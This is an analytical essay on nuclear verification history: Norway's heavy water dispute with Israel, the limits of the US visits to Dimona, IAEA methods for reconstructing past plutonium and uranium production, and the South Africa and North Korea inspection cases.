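In *Heavy Water Cheaters* (Foreign Policy, 1987), Milhollin argued that Norway's rights covered every gram of plutonium made with its water. Heavy water doesn't go into bombs, so a promise to use it peacefully is meaningful only if it also covers the plutonium the reactor makes. He also cited Norway's Foreign Ministry, which by then was saying that Israel had agreed to inspection of any facility where it used the water. He wrote that fully enforcing Norway's rights would in theory mean dismantling virtually every nuclear weapon in Israel.

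If Israel had mixed in heavy water from elsewhere, he thought Norway could claim a proportional share of the plutonium. Israel had reportedly told Norway that the 20 tonnes were half of what the reactor needed, so Norway's rights would cover half the plutonium.

This is hard to reconcile with Forland's finding that Norway could confirm the water's existence only outside the reactor. She reconstructed the negotiation as a historian, while Milhollin relied on the ministry's public description nearly thirty years later. Paust, speaking for the same ministry, claimed only a right "to inspect the water".

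The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the pledge and the right to check it had different limits. The pledge covered use, so Israel broke it by making weapons plutonium with the water, wherever the plutonium went. The right to check may still have extended no further than the reactor. Milhollin would then be right about Israel's obligations to Norway but wrong about what Norway could demand to inspect. Forland's account is probably more reliable on inspection, since Israel had fought for that limit and was unlikely to have signed without it.

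Israel's position was stronger than Milhollin allowed. Nobody can identify Norwegian heavy water once it has been mixed with other heavy water. If Forland is right, Norway had also agreed in 1959 not to check inside the plant, so its 1987 request to send in the IAEA went beyond what Israel had agreed to. Norway had let 26 years pass without another inspection. Israel's concern about bias was also reasonable, since it had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the IAEA had more than 100 member states.

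Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Because the water was mixed, no one can trace a particular litre, but the reactor's operating records would show how much Norwegian water went in and how much plutonium came out. Milhollin also pointed out that the IAEA was already inspecting American heavy water in Israel without Israeli objections. Even on the narrowest reading, Norway could ask to see whatever water was outside the reactor. Israel could have replied that all of it was inside, but then it would have publicly admitted how it was using the water. Milhollin reports that Israeli negotiators had already admitted privately that Israel used it to start Dimona.

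### Were 10.5 tonnes really all that remained?

Israel's figure can be tested with a short calculation. Milhollin estimated that a reactor like Dimona loses about 0.5% of its heavy water a year. Suppose that 20 tonnes went into use in 1963 and another in 1970, and that a constant share *r* leaked or evaporated every year. The amount left in 1990 would be:

tonnes left = 20 × (1 − r)^27 + 1 × (1 − r)^20

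| Yearly loss | Left of the 20 tonnes | Left of the 1 tonne | Total in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17.5 | 0.9 | 18.4 |
| 1% | 15.2 | 0.8 | 16.1 |
| 2.5% | 10.1 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

At Milhollin's rate, about 18.4 tonnes should have remained, some 8 tonnes more than Israel said it had. A loss of 1% a year, which he gives as normal for power reactors, would still leave 16 tonnes. To have only 10.5 tonnes left, Israel would have had to lose slightly more than 2.5% a year, about five times his estimate.

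Mixing doesn't explain the difference, because a leak from a mixed tank reduces the Norwegian water by the same percentage as the total.

Israel had also described its losses earlier, before anyone was arguing about them. In January 1965, roughly a year after the reactor started, its operators told American visitors that it had "lost" only a few hundred litres of heavy water and that most of this was still in containers. The remark appears in the visitors' report, which the US Atomic Energy Commission sent to Congress with a letter by Brown (1965). Three hundred litres of heavy water weigh about 330 kilograms, or 1.7% of 20 tonnes. If the operators still had most of it, the true loss for the year was under 1%.

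The figures from the negotiations don't agree with each other either. If Israel had nine tonnes left in 1988, as Milhollin later reported, it could not have had 10.5 tonnes in 1990 without finding more. The 10.5 figure is also exactly half of 21, so it looks more like a number the two governments agreed on than a measurement.

Still, the calculation shows only that a 0.5% loss rate and a remainder of 10.5 tonnes can't both be right. Milhollin, an outside critic, estimated the rate without Dimona's records. Vanunu said Israel had enlarged the reactor twice, and a rebuild or a bad accident could have caused the loss of several tonnes at once. Even if Israel kept the missing 8 tonnes, the calculation can't show where they went, or how much plutonium the reactor made, since that depends on how hard Israel ran it. Norway never got to see the log of refills, which could probably have settled the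 question of losses quickly.

### The American visits to Dimona

American diplomats began asking about the construction site in 1960. During a helicopter flight that September, an Israeli official told them it was a textile plant. In December the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, said it was a research reactor for peaceful purposes. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Visit to Israel by U. M. Staebler and J. W. Croach, Jr* (1961) describes the first visit, which two American scientists made in May 1961. The scientists believed their hosts had concealed nothing. The second visit, in September 1962, lasted 45 minutes.

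President Kennedy wanted something better. The United States had not built the reactor, and Shimon Peres, then deputy defence minister, thought for that reason that Israel need not admit its inspectors. Kennedy therefore had to rely on pressure. The letters published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how it went:

1. In April 1963 the American ambassador asked for two visits a year with full access. Ben-Gurion put off answering and wrote to Kennedy about the threat from Arab states, proposing a security guarantee.
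2. In May Kennedy replied that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if the United States could not get reliable information about its nuclear work.
3. In June he repeated the warning with a detailed schedule, but Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter.
4. On 5 July the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, received nearly the same letter within days of taking office. Some of his advisers read it as an ultimatum.
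5. On 19 August, after tense consultations, Eshkol agreed in principle to regular visits. He did not commit himself to two a year.

The State Department expected a research reactor to discharge its fuel about every two years. An operator making weapons plutonium would discharge it about every six months. Visits took place roughly once a year, so Israel could complete a whole production cycle between two visits.

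Eshkol had also agreed that the Americans could visit before the reactor started. They wanted this because parts of a reactor become inaccessible once it is running. They arrived on 18 January 1964, and their hosts told them that the reactor had started on 26 December.

The Atomic Energy Commission made inspection harder by keeping its regular safeguards inspectors away, because it feared other countries would take them for spies. One of its officials, Algie Wells, acknowledged that the people sent instead could not do proper materials accounting and so could not give assurance against military use. The 1964 team recommended longer visits, ideally on two days a week apart, so that the visitors could compare notes and decide what to see next.

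Later that year the State Department asked for at least two days on site, full access to operating records, independent measurements and a check on any plutonium. Eshkol refused on grounds of sovereignty. He said the Americans were guests and not "inspectors", and the Johnson administration did not push back (Cohen and Burr, 2021, *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*).

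According to the report that Brown sent to Congress, three Americans spent about ten and a half hours at Dimona on Saturday, 30 January 1965. They had asked to begin on Friday afternoon, but an Israeli escort thought too many people would still be at work. The hosts made two of them leave their cameras in the car. The schedule omitted the uranium metal plant and the fuel plant, but the visitors got both added. To see everything in time, they cut lunch from 90 minutes to 30 and broke off conversations with scientists, "sometimes rather rudely".

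The inspectors never entered one room that Israel had equipped for turning plutonium compounds into metal. They also missed the space once set aside for a small plutonium separation plant, which their hosts said now held filters.

In one day, the team drew up a balance for the natural uranium from the site's master log, separate conversations and a partial count. They traced 24.3 of the 25 tonnes that Dimona had reportedly received. But one of them had read in a trade journal that Israel had ordered some 80 tons of uranium concentrate from abroad. At the yield of an earlier batch, that would contain about 40 tonnes of uranium, far more than they had traced. The Israelis ruled that questions about the order were outside the scope of the visit. The team had therefore shown that the declaration was roughly correct, but could not find out whether it was complete.

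The team concluded that there was "no near term possibility" of a weapons programme at Dimona. It thought Israel had no plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel and would need perhaps two years to fit one into an existing building.

In fact, Israel had finished such a plant by 1965, with six storeys underground at the same site, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*. It stayed hidden partly because few people knew of it. A French firm had supplied it under a secret part of the Dimona deal, and French officials gave Washington partial and misleading answers. Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. The journalist Seymour Hersh, citing anonymous Israelis, wrote that the staff showed the Americans a fake control room.

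The cover story was also partly true. Dimona had budget trouble in 1965, and its director complained about this at length. He told the visitors that Israel would send the spent fuel to France for processing, but Israel processed it at Dimona.

*1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a US intelligence report of December 1960 which stated outright that Dimona would include a plutonium separation plant. Later assessments treated the question as open, for reasons that are still unclear. The US team that visited in 1966 allowed a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit, and recommended watching the whole country for a hidden plant.

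In March 1967, sources in Tel Aviv reported that Israel had finished, or was about to finish, a separation plant at Dimona. The State Department's intelligence chief wanted the next visitors to check this. A team visited in late April, though nobody has established whether its members knew of the report. The team wrote that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

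The visits failed because of their terms. An announced visit gives the host time to hide things, and an escort decides which doors to open. Visitors can do little more in one day than follow the escort's route. At Dimona they also took no samples, though samples might have picked up traces of a separation plant they could not see, and nothing recorded how the reactor was run between visits.

Cohen and Burr think that the rules Eshkol rejected would have given the Americans a realistic chance of success. They are probably right, mainly because of the measurements and the records. But the 1964 team had warned that even its own more intrusive procedure could not prove that Dimona was peaceful, and the IAEA later missed Iraq's secret programme despite having formal inspection rights.

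A clean report from a weak inspection can also do harm. The State Department relied on the 1965 findings when it let Eshkol postpone the next visit. The department had told the inspectors beforehand that evidence of peaceful use could help reassure Egypt's president, so the US government had an interest in a clean report even while it was looking for a weapons programme.

### What moved Israel, and how far

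Norway had a right to inspect but very little to threaten Israel with. The United States had no such right, but it had much more leverage because Israel badly needed its support. Kennedy's threat to damage the alliance, and his persistence when Ben-Gurion changed the subject, got American visitors into the site within ten months of the first request. But Washington also valued the alliance, so Eshkol could guess that it would not carry out the threat over the length of a visit or the right to take measurements.

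Norway's threats were weaker because ending supply puts little pressure on a recipient when the goods last for decades. Israel had needed only one extra tonne of Norwegian heavy water in the 29 years before Norway stopped exporting it in 1988. A supplier of fuel or spare parts would have more leverage.

The demand that Israel return the water had more force. Milhollin believed that taking it back would probably close the reactor. The dispute did end with Israel giving up 10.5 tonnes, but it chose this over opening its records. That choice suggests that Israel could spare the water by then, perhaps because it had other supplies, and that it cared much more about keeping the reactor's history secret.

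Milhollin also wanted Norway to seek Israel's censure at the United Nations or its expulsion from the IAEA, and to ask publicly for American help, which could have supplied the pressure Norway lacked. American officials said they supported Norway "in principle" but that Norway had not officially asked them to get involved.

Publicity mainly influenced the Norwegian government. The ministry went from denying the problem to requesting an inspection in about three months, and parliament rejected a compromise that Norwegian negotiators had accepted. Milhollin is not a neutral judge of his own campaign, but the order of events supports him on this. There is less evidence that newspaper articles influenced Israel, which refused inspection throughout. The American visits depended on secrecy, which let Eshkol give way without defending himself in public but also prevented outside experts from pointing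 out how little the visitors had been able to see.

The choice of inspector involves a similar trade-off. Israel turned down American safeguards in 1956 and accepted Norwegian ones, then turned down the IAEA in 1987 and offered to admit Norwegians the following year. Both times it preferred the inspector with less experience. Forland notes that in the 1950s only the United States had developed methods for checking another country's nuclear activities. A small supplier might still be right to accept such an offer, since some access is better than none, but it should borrow specialists for the inspection and insist on taking samples.

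Both governments accepted substitutes that Israel did not have to call inspections. The Americans settled for "visits", which showed them part of what Israel had but were too easily taken to show more. The limits of Norway's buy-back were clearer. It permanently kept 10.5 tonnes of heavy water out of any Israeli reactor, which was better than the 1988 plan to look at drums. But Norway gave up its best chance of learning how much plutonium its water had helped make, because once the water was returned, nothing remained in Israel that both sides agreed Norway could inspect.

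The United States could perhaps have offered Israel something in return for access. Ben-Gurion kept raising a security guarantee, and Robert Komer, one of Kennedy's advisers, thought Israel would go ahead with its nuclear programme unless it got one. Kennedy refused to link the two because he thought openly favouring Israel would damage American relations with Arab states. The 1965 team suggested a smaller bargain, in which Israel would get research money if it lifted the secrecy at Dimona. The visits continued on Israel's terms until 1969, when President Nixon ended them and accepted Israel's nuclear status as long as it stayed secret.

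## Reconstructing past use from records and physical traces

The American visitors to Dimona in 1965 had one day to trace its uranium. Inspectors with months of access can also compare the operator's log with records kept for other purposes, such as electricity readings, and with chemical traces on the equipment.

In the early 1990s the IAEA tried to reconstruct past nuclear production in South Africa and North Korea. South Africa handed over fifteen years of operating records, and by September 1993 the agency accepted its account of the bomb-grade uranium it had made. North Korea declared about 100 grams of plutonium. Laboratory results contradicted the declaration within months, but the IAEA could not determine whether the country had hidden grams or kilograms. Neither case mainly involved misused imports, because both countries had built their key plants themselves, but inspectors would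 use the same methods on an imported reactor.

### The order of work

Some evidence lasts for decades and some can disappear in an afternoon. That suggests the following order:

1. Freeze the scene and the records. Inspectors seal rooms and stores, copy logbooks and computer disks, and ask the operator to stop moving material. The supplier should also preserve its own shipping papers and letters, which the recipient has had no chance to alter.
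2. Fix a baseline. Inspectors count, weigh and sample everything present on one date. They try to visit all the sites at nearly the same time, so that nobody can show them the same material twice.
3. Rebuild the history. Starting from the baseline, they work backwards through accounts, operating logs, fuel deliveries and waste.
4. Look for contradictions, especially between records that different people kept for different reasons. A bookkeeper can change a production figure easily enough, but the electricity readings, the maintenance diary and the waste tank then have to change with it.
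5. Interview the staff. An inspector who already knows the records can ask why the plant stopped in a particular week, and has some chance of recognising a false answer.

Inspectors conduct interviews last, partly because every question reveals some of what they know. They have good reason to interview someone earlier if they need the abbreviations in the logbooks explained, or if an elderly engineer may not be available the next year. The steps also repeat, since inspectors usually return to the records when they find a contradiction.

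### When a gap in the accounts matters

Inspectors use the history and the baseline to calculate a material balance, the difference between what should be present and what they measure. Suppose a plant began with 20 kilograms of plutonium, received 400 and shipped out 390, and inspectors now find 22. The balance is 20 + 400 − 390 − 22 = 8 kilograms, the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out the possibility of making a bomb.

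Whether anyone should worry depends on how well the operator measured. Every term in the balance has an error, and if the errors are independent, the typical error of the balance is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table compares a plant that measured its plutonium to within 0.2% with one that measured it to within 3%. In both cases, the inspectors have just measured the closing stock to within 0.2%.

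| Term | Amount (kg) | Error with good records (kg) | Error with poor records (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Additions | 400 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Removals | 390 | 0.78 | 11.7 |
| Closing stock | 22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Whole balance | 8 missing | 1.1 | 16.8 |

With good records, the gap is about seven times the typical error. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the plant has lost plutonium, somebody has taken it, or somebody has falsified the books. With poor records, the gap is half the typical error, and chance alone would produce one at least that large more than half the time.

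The records are too poor to show whether the operator removed any material. They are consistent with no loss, but also with the removal of 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs by the IAEA's measure. Careful measurement today barely reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all the error comes from material that passed through the plant years ago.

Random errors partly cancel over time, but a bias accumulates. If the plant's scale reads 0.5% heavy for deliveries and correctly for shipments, it creates a false loss of 2 kilograms in every period like this one. After ten such periods, the false loss has reached 20 kilograms, while the random error has grown only to about 3.5. Inspectors therefore want the calibration records as well as the weights. They also have to allow for material stuck in pipes and filters, which is missing from the books but still in the plant.

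Governments with no foreign inspector to deceive also have large gaps in their nuclear material accounts. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) lists gaps of 2.4 tonnes for American plutonium and 3.2 tonnes for American highly enriched uranium, and 0.29 and 0.22 tonnes for the British equivalents. At 8 kilograms per bomb, the American plutonium gap equals 300 bombs. The usual explanations are missing documents and crude early instruments. An accused country with the same gap would probably offer the same explanations, and they could well be true.

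The arithmetic works for anything people can count, including the bacterial growth media that UN inspectors traced in Iraq. But it can only use recorded amounts, so inspectors need physical evidence to find material that nobody recorded.

### Particles and the age of plutonium

Work with uranium or plutonium leaves particles on benches, ducts and door handles, and these particles are hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to collect swipe samples, and laboratories measure which isotopes the samples contain. If an operator says that a plant made only reactor fuel at 3–5% uranium-235, a particle enriched to 90% contradicts that claim.

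Swipe samples are much better at showing what material someone handled than how much. A particle in a sample might also have arrived on second-hand equipment or a visitor's shoe, so inspectors compare many samples and ask where the equipment came from. Even after a strong result, the source of the material can remain in dispute, as it did with the uranium the IAEA found at a bombed site in Syria.

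With plutonium, the laboratory can also work out a date. Reactor plutonium includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the count starts again from roughly zero when someone purifies the plutonium. Ignoring the slow decay of the americium itself:

age in years ≈ 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

A year after purification, plutonium contains about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241. That number rises to about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. A good laboratory can easily tell these ratios apart.

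*Trace Actinides in Plutonium Reference Materials* describes a second way to date plutonium, based on the uranium it decays into. If the two dates agree, the result is harder to dispute. In *Verification of the content, isotopic composition and age of plutonium*, physicists used the americium method to date a set of plutonium-beryllium neutron sources, and the ages matched the recorded production dates.

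Dating plutonium by its americium content shows when it was last purified, not when the reactor made it. If the purification left some americium behind, the plutonium looks older than it is. A sample that mixes two batches can also give an age between theirs, unless the laboratory examines the particles one at a time.

### Estimating a reactor's lifetime output

The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change atoms in the reactor's permanent parts. These changes remain even if an operator removes the fuel and burns the logbooks. Steve Fetter's *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993) proposed checking countries' declarations of past production by measuring long-lived radioactive atoms in the permanent parts of the core. Most later work has used the ratio between two stable isotopes, so the evidence doesn't fade.

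Boron is a good example. Reactor graphite contains a trace of it as an impurity, with about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio falls as the reactor runs:

boron-10 ÷ boron-11 ≈ 0.25 × e^(−σΦ)

Here Φ is the fluence, the number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them. A laboratory measures the ratio and solves for Φ. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, Jung and Göttsche (2022) work through a hypothetical sample with a ratio of 0.04 from North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon. About five-sixths of the boron-10 has gone, and the fluence is roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre.

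A computer model of the reactor then converts fluence into the amount of plutonium made near that spot, and samples from other places allow an estimate for the whole core. The conversion depends on burn-up, the energy the operator drew from each kilogram of fuel before removing it, because plutonium that stays in a reactor for a long time also starts to split.

In heavy water reactors, neutrons use up boron-10 too quickly for it to be a useful indicator. Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, proposed instead using chlorine, calcium, titanium or nickel, which occur as impurities in the aluminium vessel that holds the heavy water, close to the fuel. They modelled Canada's NRX, the design India received as CIRUS, and calculated the plutonium total separately for each fuel channel so that inspectors could compare several estimates.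 In one simulated example, the reactor had made 264 kilograms of plutonium over its lifetime.

The published errors are not all measures of the same thing:

| Reactor | Published error | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite, well documented | Standard error under 2% (Wood and colleagues) | Lifetime output of the whole reactor |
| Graphite, standard sampling | ±3–7% (Gasner and Glaser) | Lifetime output of the whole reactor |
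| Yongbyon type, burn-up known fairly well | 3.4% (Jung and Göttsche) | One place in the core, simulated |
| Yongbyon type, burn-up known poorly | 8.4% (Jung and Göttsche) | One place in the core, simulated |
| Heavy water, burn-up known fairly well | 7% (Jung and Göttsche) | One place in the core, simulated |
| Heavy water, burn-up known poorly | 10% (Jung and Göttsche) | One place in the core, simulated |

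The graphite method has the best evidence. Researchers tried it on a full-sized British power reactor in 1995–96. For heavy water reactors, Wood and colleagues record only a proof of principle, in 2012. The simulated figures leave out some sources of error, including the exact size of the fuel rods, so a real inspection could be less accurate.

For a heavy water reactor that had made 264 kilograms of plutonium, an error of 7–10% would be 18 to 26 kilograms, or two to three bombs' worth. An estimate with that error couldn't show whether one bomb's worth was missing, but it would expose a government that had declared half its true output. India could in principle let inspectors sample the vessel at CIRUS to estimate roughly how much plutonium the reactor made in fifty years. If an operator has replaced a reactor's vessel, inspectors can use the new one to estimate only what the reactor has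 made since the replacement.

The result still depends on records. The error in Jung and Göttsche's estimate for Yongbyon more than doubles when inspectors know less about how long fuel stayed in the reactor.

Past uranium enrichment is much harder to reconstruct. American researchers looked for a similar trace in enrichment plants but found none from which they could readily work out past production, and in 2014 Wood and colleagues still described the methods as under development. In 1991 the IAEA had to check an enrichment plant in South Africa mainly from paper records.

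### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and the country then listed all the nuclear material it held at the end of that month. It previously enriched uranium at two plants at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. The pilot plant made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, and the larger Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant made fuel for the Koeberg power station. The main question was whether the pilot plant had made more material than the list showed.

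South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation first offered the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors wanted more, and got the accounts of both plants, the history of all uranium movements including imports, the corporation's own yearly figures for unaccounted material, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption. The rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of these records went back to the mid-1970s. A speaker in an oral history from PNNL, a US government laboratory, says the IAEA could check completeness only because the older records happened to survive.

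According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team could not read every record, so it made random checks across the whole period and closely studied the times when production had risen or fallen. The electricity data were useful because a secret production run would have needed power. But the data began only in 1980, and the plant had made its first highly enriched uranium before August 1979, when technical problems stopped it for two years. For that first run, the team had to rely on the other records.

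The team also tested samples to see whether anyone had fed imported low-enriched uranium into the plants. The suspicion was reasonable because a plant that starts with low-enriched uranium can make more bomb-grade uranium with the same effort. The team found no evidence that this had happened, but South Africa withheld the shipping papers for some imports to protect its suppliers' identities.

The team then calculated a balance for uranium-235. All the uranium-235 that entered a plant should have come out in the enriched product or the depleted uranium, apart from whatever stayed in the equipment. The figures didn't match for either plant. The IAEA didn't state the size of either gap in kilograms in its two public reports, so outsiders can't judge how serious the gaps were.

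The likely cause was poor measurement. Managers had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which was worth little. There is so much depleted uranium that a small measurement error matters a great deal. In a hypothetical plant with 100 tonnes of it, misjudging the uranium-235 content by 0.02 percentage points would shift the uranium-235 balance by 20 kilograms. The managers had also been unwilling to stop production to drain equipment for an exact count.

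In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete. The finding was cautious because the gaps remained. Team members returned to South Africa four more times. They reviewed particular periods of operation and shutdown with the corporation's staff, examined many thousands of records, and took copies and some of the originals. Technical reports written while the plant was operating described chemical losses peculiar to its process, which had affected its output.

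The explanations reduced the pilot plant's gap to within the normal uncertainty of such records, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The team also asked how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, given its equipment and running time. This second check was useful because a balance can't detect production if someone has left both the feed and the product out of the records. The IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. The larger plant's gap was still unresolved in September 1993. The team had given it lower priority because the plant was designed for low-enriched uranium.

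### What South Africa had not said

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had once built nuclear weapons. The country had completed six and had the uranium core for a seventh. Technicians had melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. So the uranium list the IAEA had been checking was apparently accurate, although South Africa had not disclosed the uranium's earlier use.

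The earlier inspections had come close to uncovering the weapons programme. In 1992 the team asked to see Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari Desert, and found a metal building with a large concrete ramp. The air force said it used the building for storage and as a workshop. The team took samples and correctly reported no evidence of nuclear tests, but South Africa had sunk two test shafts there in 1976 and 1977. The corporation also told the team about an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mossel Bay. The team saw no need to visit, since nobody had built anything. In 1993 it learned that the plan had included possible plutonium production for the weapons programme.

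After the announcement, South Africa let the IAEA's team and weapons specialists interview the main staff and visit every weapons site they asked to see. The team matched the corporation's transfer records against those of Armscor, the state arms company, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had come back. It also compared serial numbers on surviving weapon parts with logbooks kept during assembly. It could do less with natural and depleted uranium, because the programme had treated them as ordinary metal and kept no record of transfers.

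South Africa destroyed most of its weapons documents between 17 and 23 March, finishing the day before the speech. There was good reason to destroy bomb designs, and the IAEA itself recommended destroying more. But the inspectors had no chance to say beforehand which papers they needed. They could check the amount of uranium better than the history of the weapons because the production records survived.

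### North Korea, 1992 to 1995

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its first list of nuclear material. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium at Yongbyon in one operation in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from its small reactor. It also admitted separating a few grams elsewhere in 1975. Its foreign minister told American visitors that inspectors could see anything they liked, even places not on the list, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

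The separation plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory, was unfinished but had already worked. Inspectors took plutonium and waste and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled purified plutonium. The plant had no proper way to sample the most radioactive waste, so its technicians improvised, and officials said some of them received excessive doses of radiation. By July the results disagreed with the declaration. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes three contradictions:

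- Americium in the glove boxes pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.
- The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium North Korea had presented. That share grows as fuel stays in the reactor, so waste and product from the same rods should match.
- The fuel had spent more time under neutrons than North Korea claimed, so it should have yielded more plutonium.

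North Korea responded that waste from 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Uneven irradiation is normal, and some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the results. But they couldn't account for the residues inside the plant's glove boxes. According to the IAEA, North Korea started building the plant only around 1987, so waste from 1975 was a poor explanation for those residues. North Korea also supplied few operating records to support its claims.

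The analysis showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The extra plutonium was probably a few tens of grams at most if it came from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the small reactor.

Albright's estimate of how much plutonium North Korea had separated varies widely, almost entirely because the amount of fuel removed from the reactor is unknown. The mix of isotopes in the samples implied about 0.27–0.30 kilograms of plutonium in each tonne of fuel. American intelligence knew that the reactor had stopped for about 70 days in 1989, which was long enough to unload between half the core and all of it. That would be 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel, containing 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. But if North Korea had removed only the damaged rods, it had processed about 0.45 tonnes, containing roughly 0.13 kilograms. The highest figure is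 about a hundred times the lowest.

Inspectors could have answered this from the waste, because processing more fuel leaves more waste. American satellite pictures showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. One, near the research reactor, was a concrete structure that had been covered with earth and landscaped. The other was a building about 150 metres from the separation plant. Early pictures showed two storeys and trenches for what looked like pipes to the plant, but in later ones earth hid the lower storey. Inspectors had visited this building on 14 September 1992 and seen a single-storey structure under military control.

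The IAEA asked to return, take samples below ground and visit the other site. North Korea refused, saying that both were military sites with no nuclear role and that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the agency's reply that it had first found the contradictions in its own samples and could not then ignore the pictures. The agency offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, and in February 1993 it demanded a special inspection. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's Board found the country in breach of its agreement. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but still didn't open the two sites.

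The IAEA had one more chance to reconstruct the small reactor's history in spring 1994, when North Korea shut it down to unload it. The agency wanted a few hundred of the roughly 7,700 fuel rods from known positions. Rods near the centre of a core receive several times as many neutrons as rods at the edge, so inspectors who knew each rod's position could have judged whether it had been there since 1986 or had replaced another in 1989. North Korea offered samples after the rods had gone into the storage pond, when nobody could tell where each had come from, and the IAEA refused. The operators worked around the clock with a new machine and unloaded nearly the whole core in under a month. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

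In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. It could put off full inspection of its past until a significant part of the new reactors was complete, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, concludes that the United States had decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, but not the production of more. At the end of 1995 the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's original declaration.

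### What cooperation, records and intact plants each contributed

The two cases began more similarly than they ended. In September 1992 the IAEA had unexplained results in both countries, and both governments were hiding something, which in South Africa's case was its nuclear bombs.

Intact equipment mattered most for catching a false declaration. North Korea's separation plant was still standing, its glove boxes uncleaned, and inspectors found contradictions in the country's declaration within about two months, with hardly any help from the records. In South Africa, workers had cleaned out the weapons workshops and removed the part of the pilot plant that made bomb-grade uranium. Inspectors would probably have learned less from swipe samples there.

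Records allowed the IAEA to check quantities. South Africa's showed when the plant ran, what went in and what came out. If South Africa had kept only the required five years of records, inspectors could still have weighed the stored uranium, but they would have had little to compare it with. Samples from North Korea could show how many times the plant had run and what sort of fuel it had used. To calculate the quantity in kilograms, the IAEA also needed the reactor's logs, the waste or the undisturbed core.

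Inspectors might need fewer records today. If the graphite method gave the Yongbyon reactor's total plutonium output to within 10%, they could subtract the plutonium in the spent fuel from 1994, which Albright put at 25 kilograms, give or take 8. They would have to measure that fuel much more accurately, but the remainder should then be precise enough to distinguish 100 grams from 10 kilograms. The method was still at the proof-of-principle stage in 1994. Reprocessing waste may also become more useful. DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), a German physics conference programme, includes a method by Benjamin Jung for working out from this waste what kind of reactor the fuel came from and how the operator ran it. In a first test on real data, the method gave correct results for a reactor of the same general type as Yongbyon's, though inspectors would still need access to the waste.

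Because South Africa cooperated, the IAEA team could go back to the people who had run the plant and ask for more records when the figures didn't match. In North Korea, the IAEA requested access after each discrepancy, and each request led to a dispute about whether the IAEA was entitled to make it.

A government with missing nuclear material has much more reason to refuse an inspector's request for records than one whose material is all accounted for, so it is too simple to say that North Korea should have behaved like South Africa. By 1991 South Africa had given up its weapons and returned the uranium to storage, so it had little to lose from an accurate count. It was less open about the weapons themselves, which it still wanted to keep secret. If North Korea had several kilograms of undeclared plutonium and meant to keep it, the logs and the waste would have revealed this to inspectors.

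## Deciding whether the case can be closed

At one meeting in September 2026, the IAEA's Board of Governors closed its case against Syria and voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Syria had once hidden a reactor, whereas Iran had declared most of the uranium in question, and inspectors had never reported that any of it went into a weapon. But Syria's new government had let inspectors see what was left, while Iran had kept them out of its bombed sites for more than a year.

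In both cases the inspectors acted for an international body, not for a supplier. North Korea, which reportedly built the Syrian reactor, did not want it inspected. A supplier investigating its own export must choose among the same conclusions as the IAEA, but it can act on them more freely. It can stop deliveries on suspicion alone, whereas the IAEA needs reasons that most of the Board's 35 governments will accept.

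### What inspectors can conclude

| Conclusion | What it asserts | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation established | The state broke a particular duty | Whether anything went to weapons | Syria in 2011, Iran in June 2025 |
| Questions resolved | The inspectors have adequate answers to the questions they raised | Anything nobody knew to ask about | Syria in 2026 |
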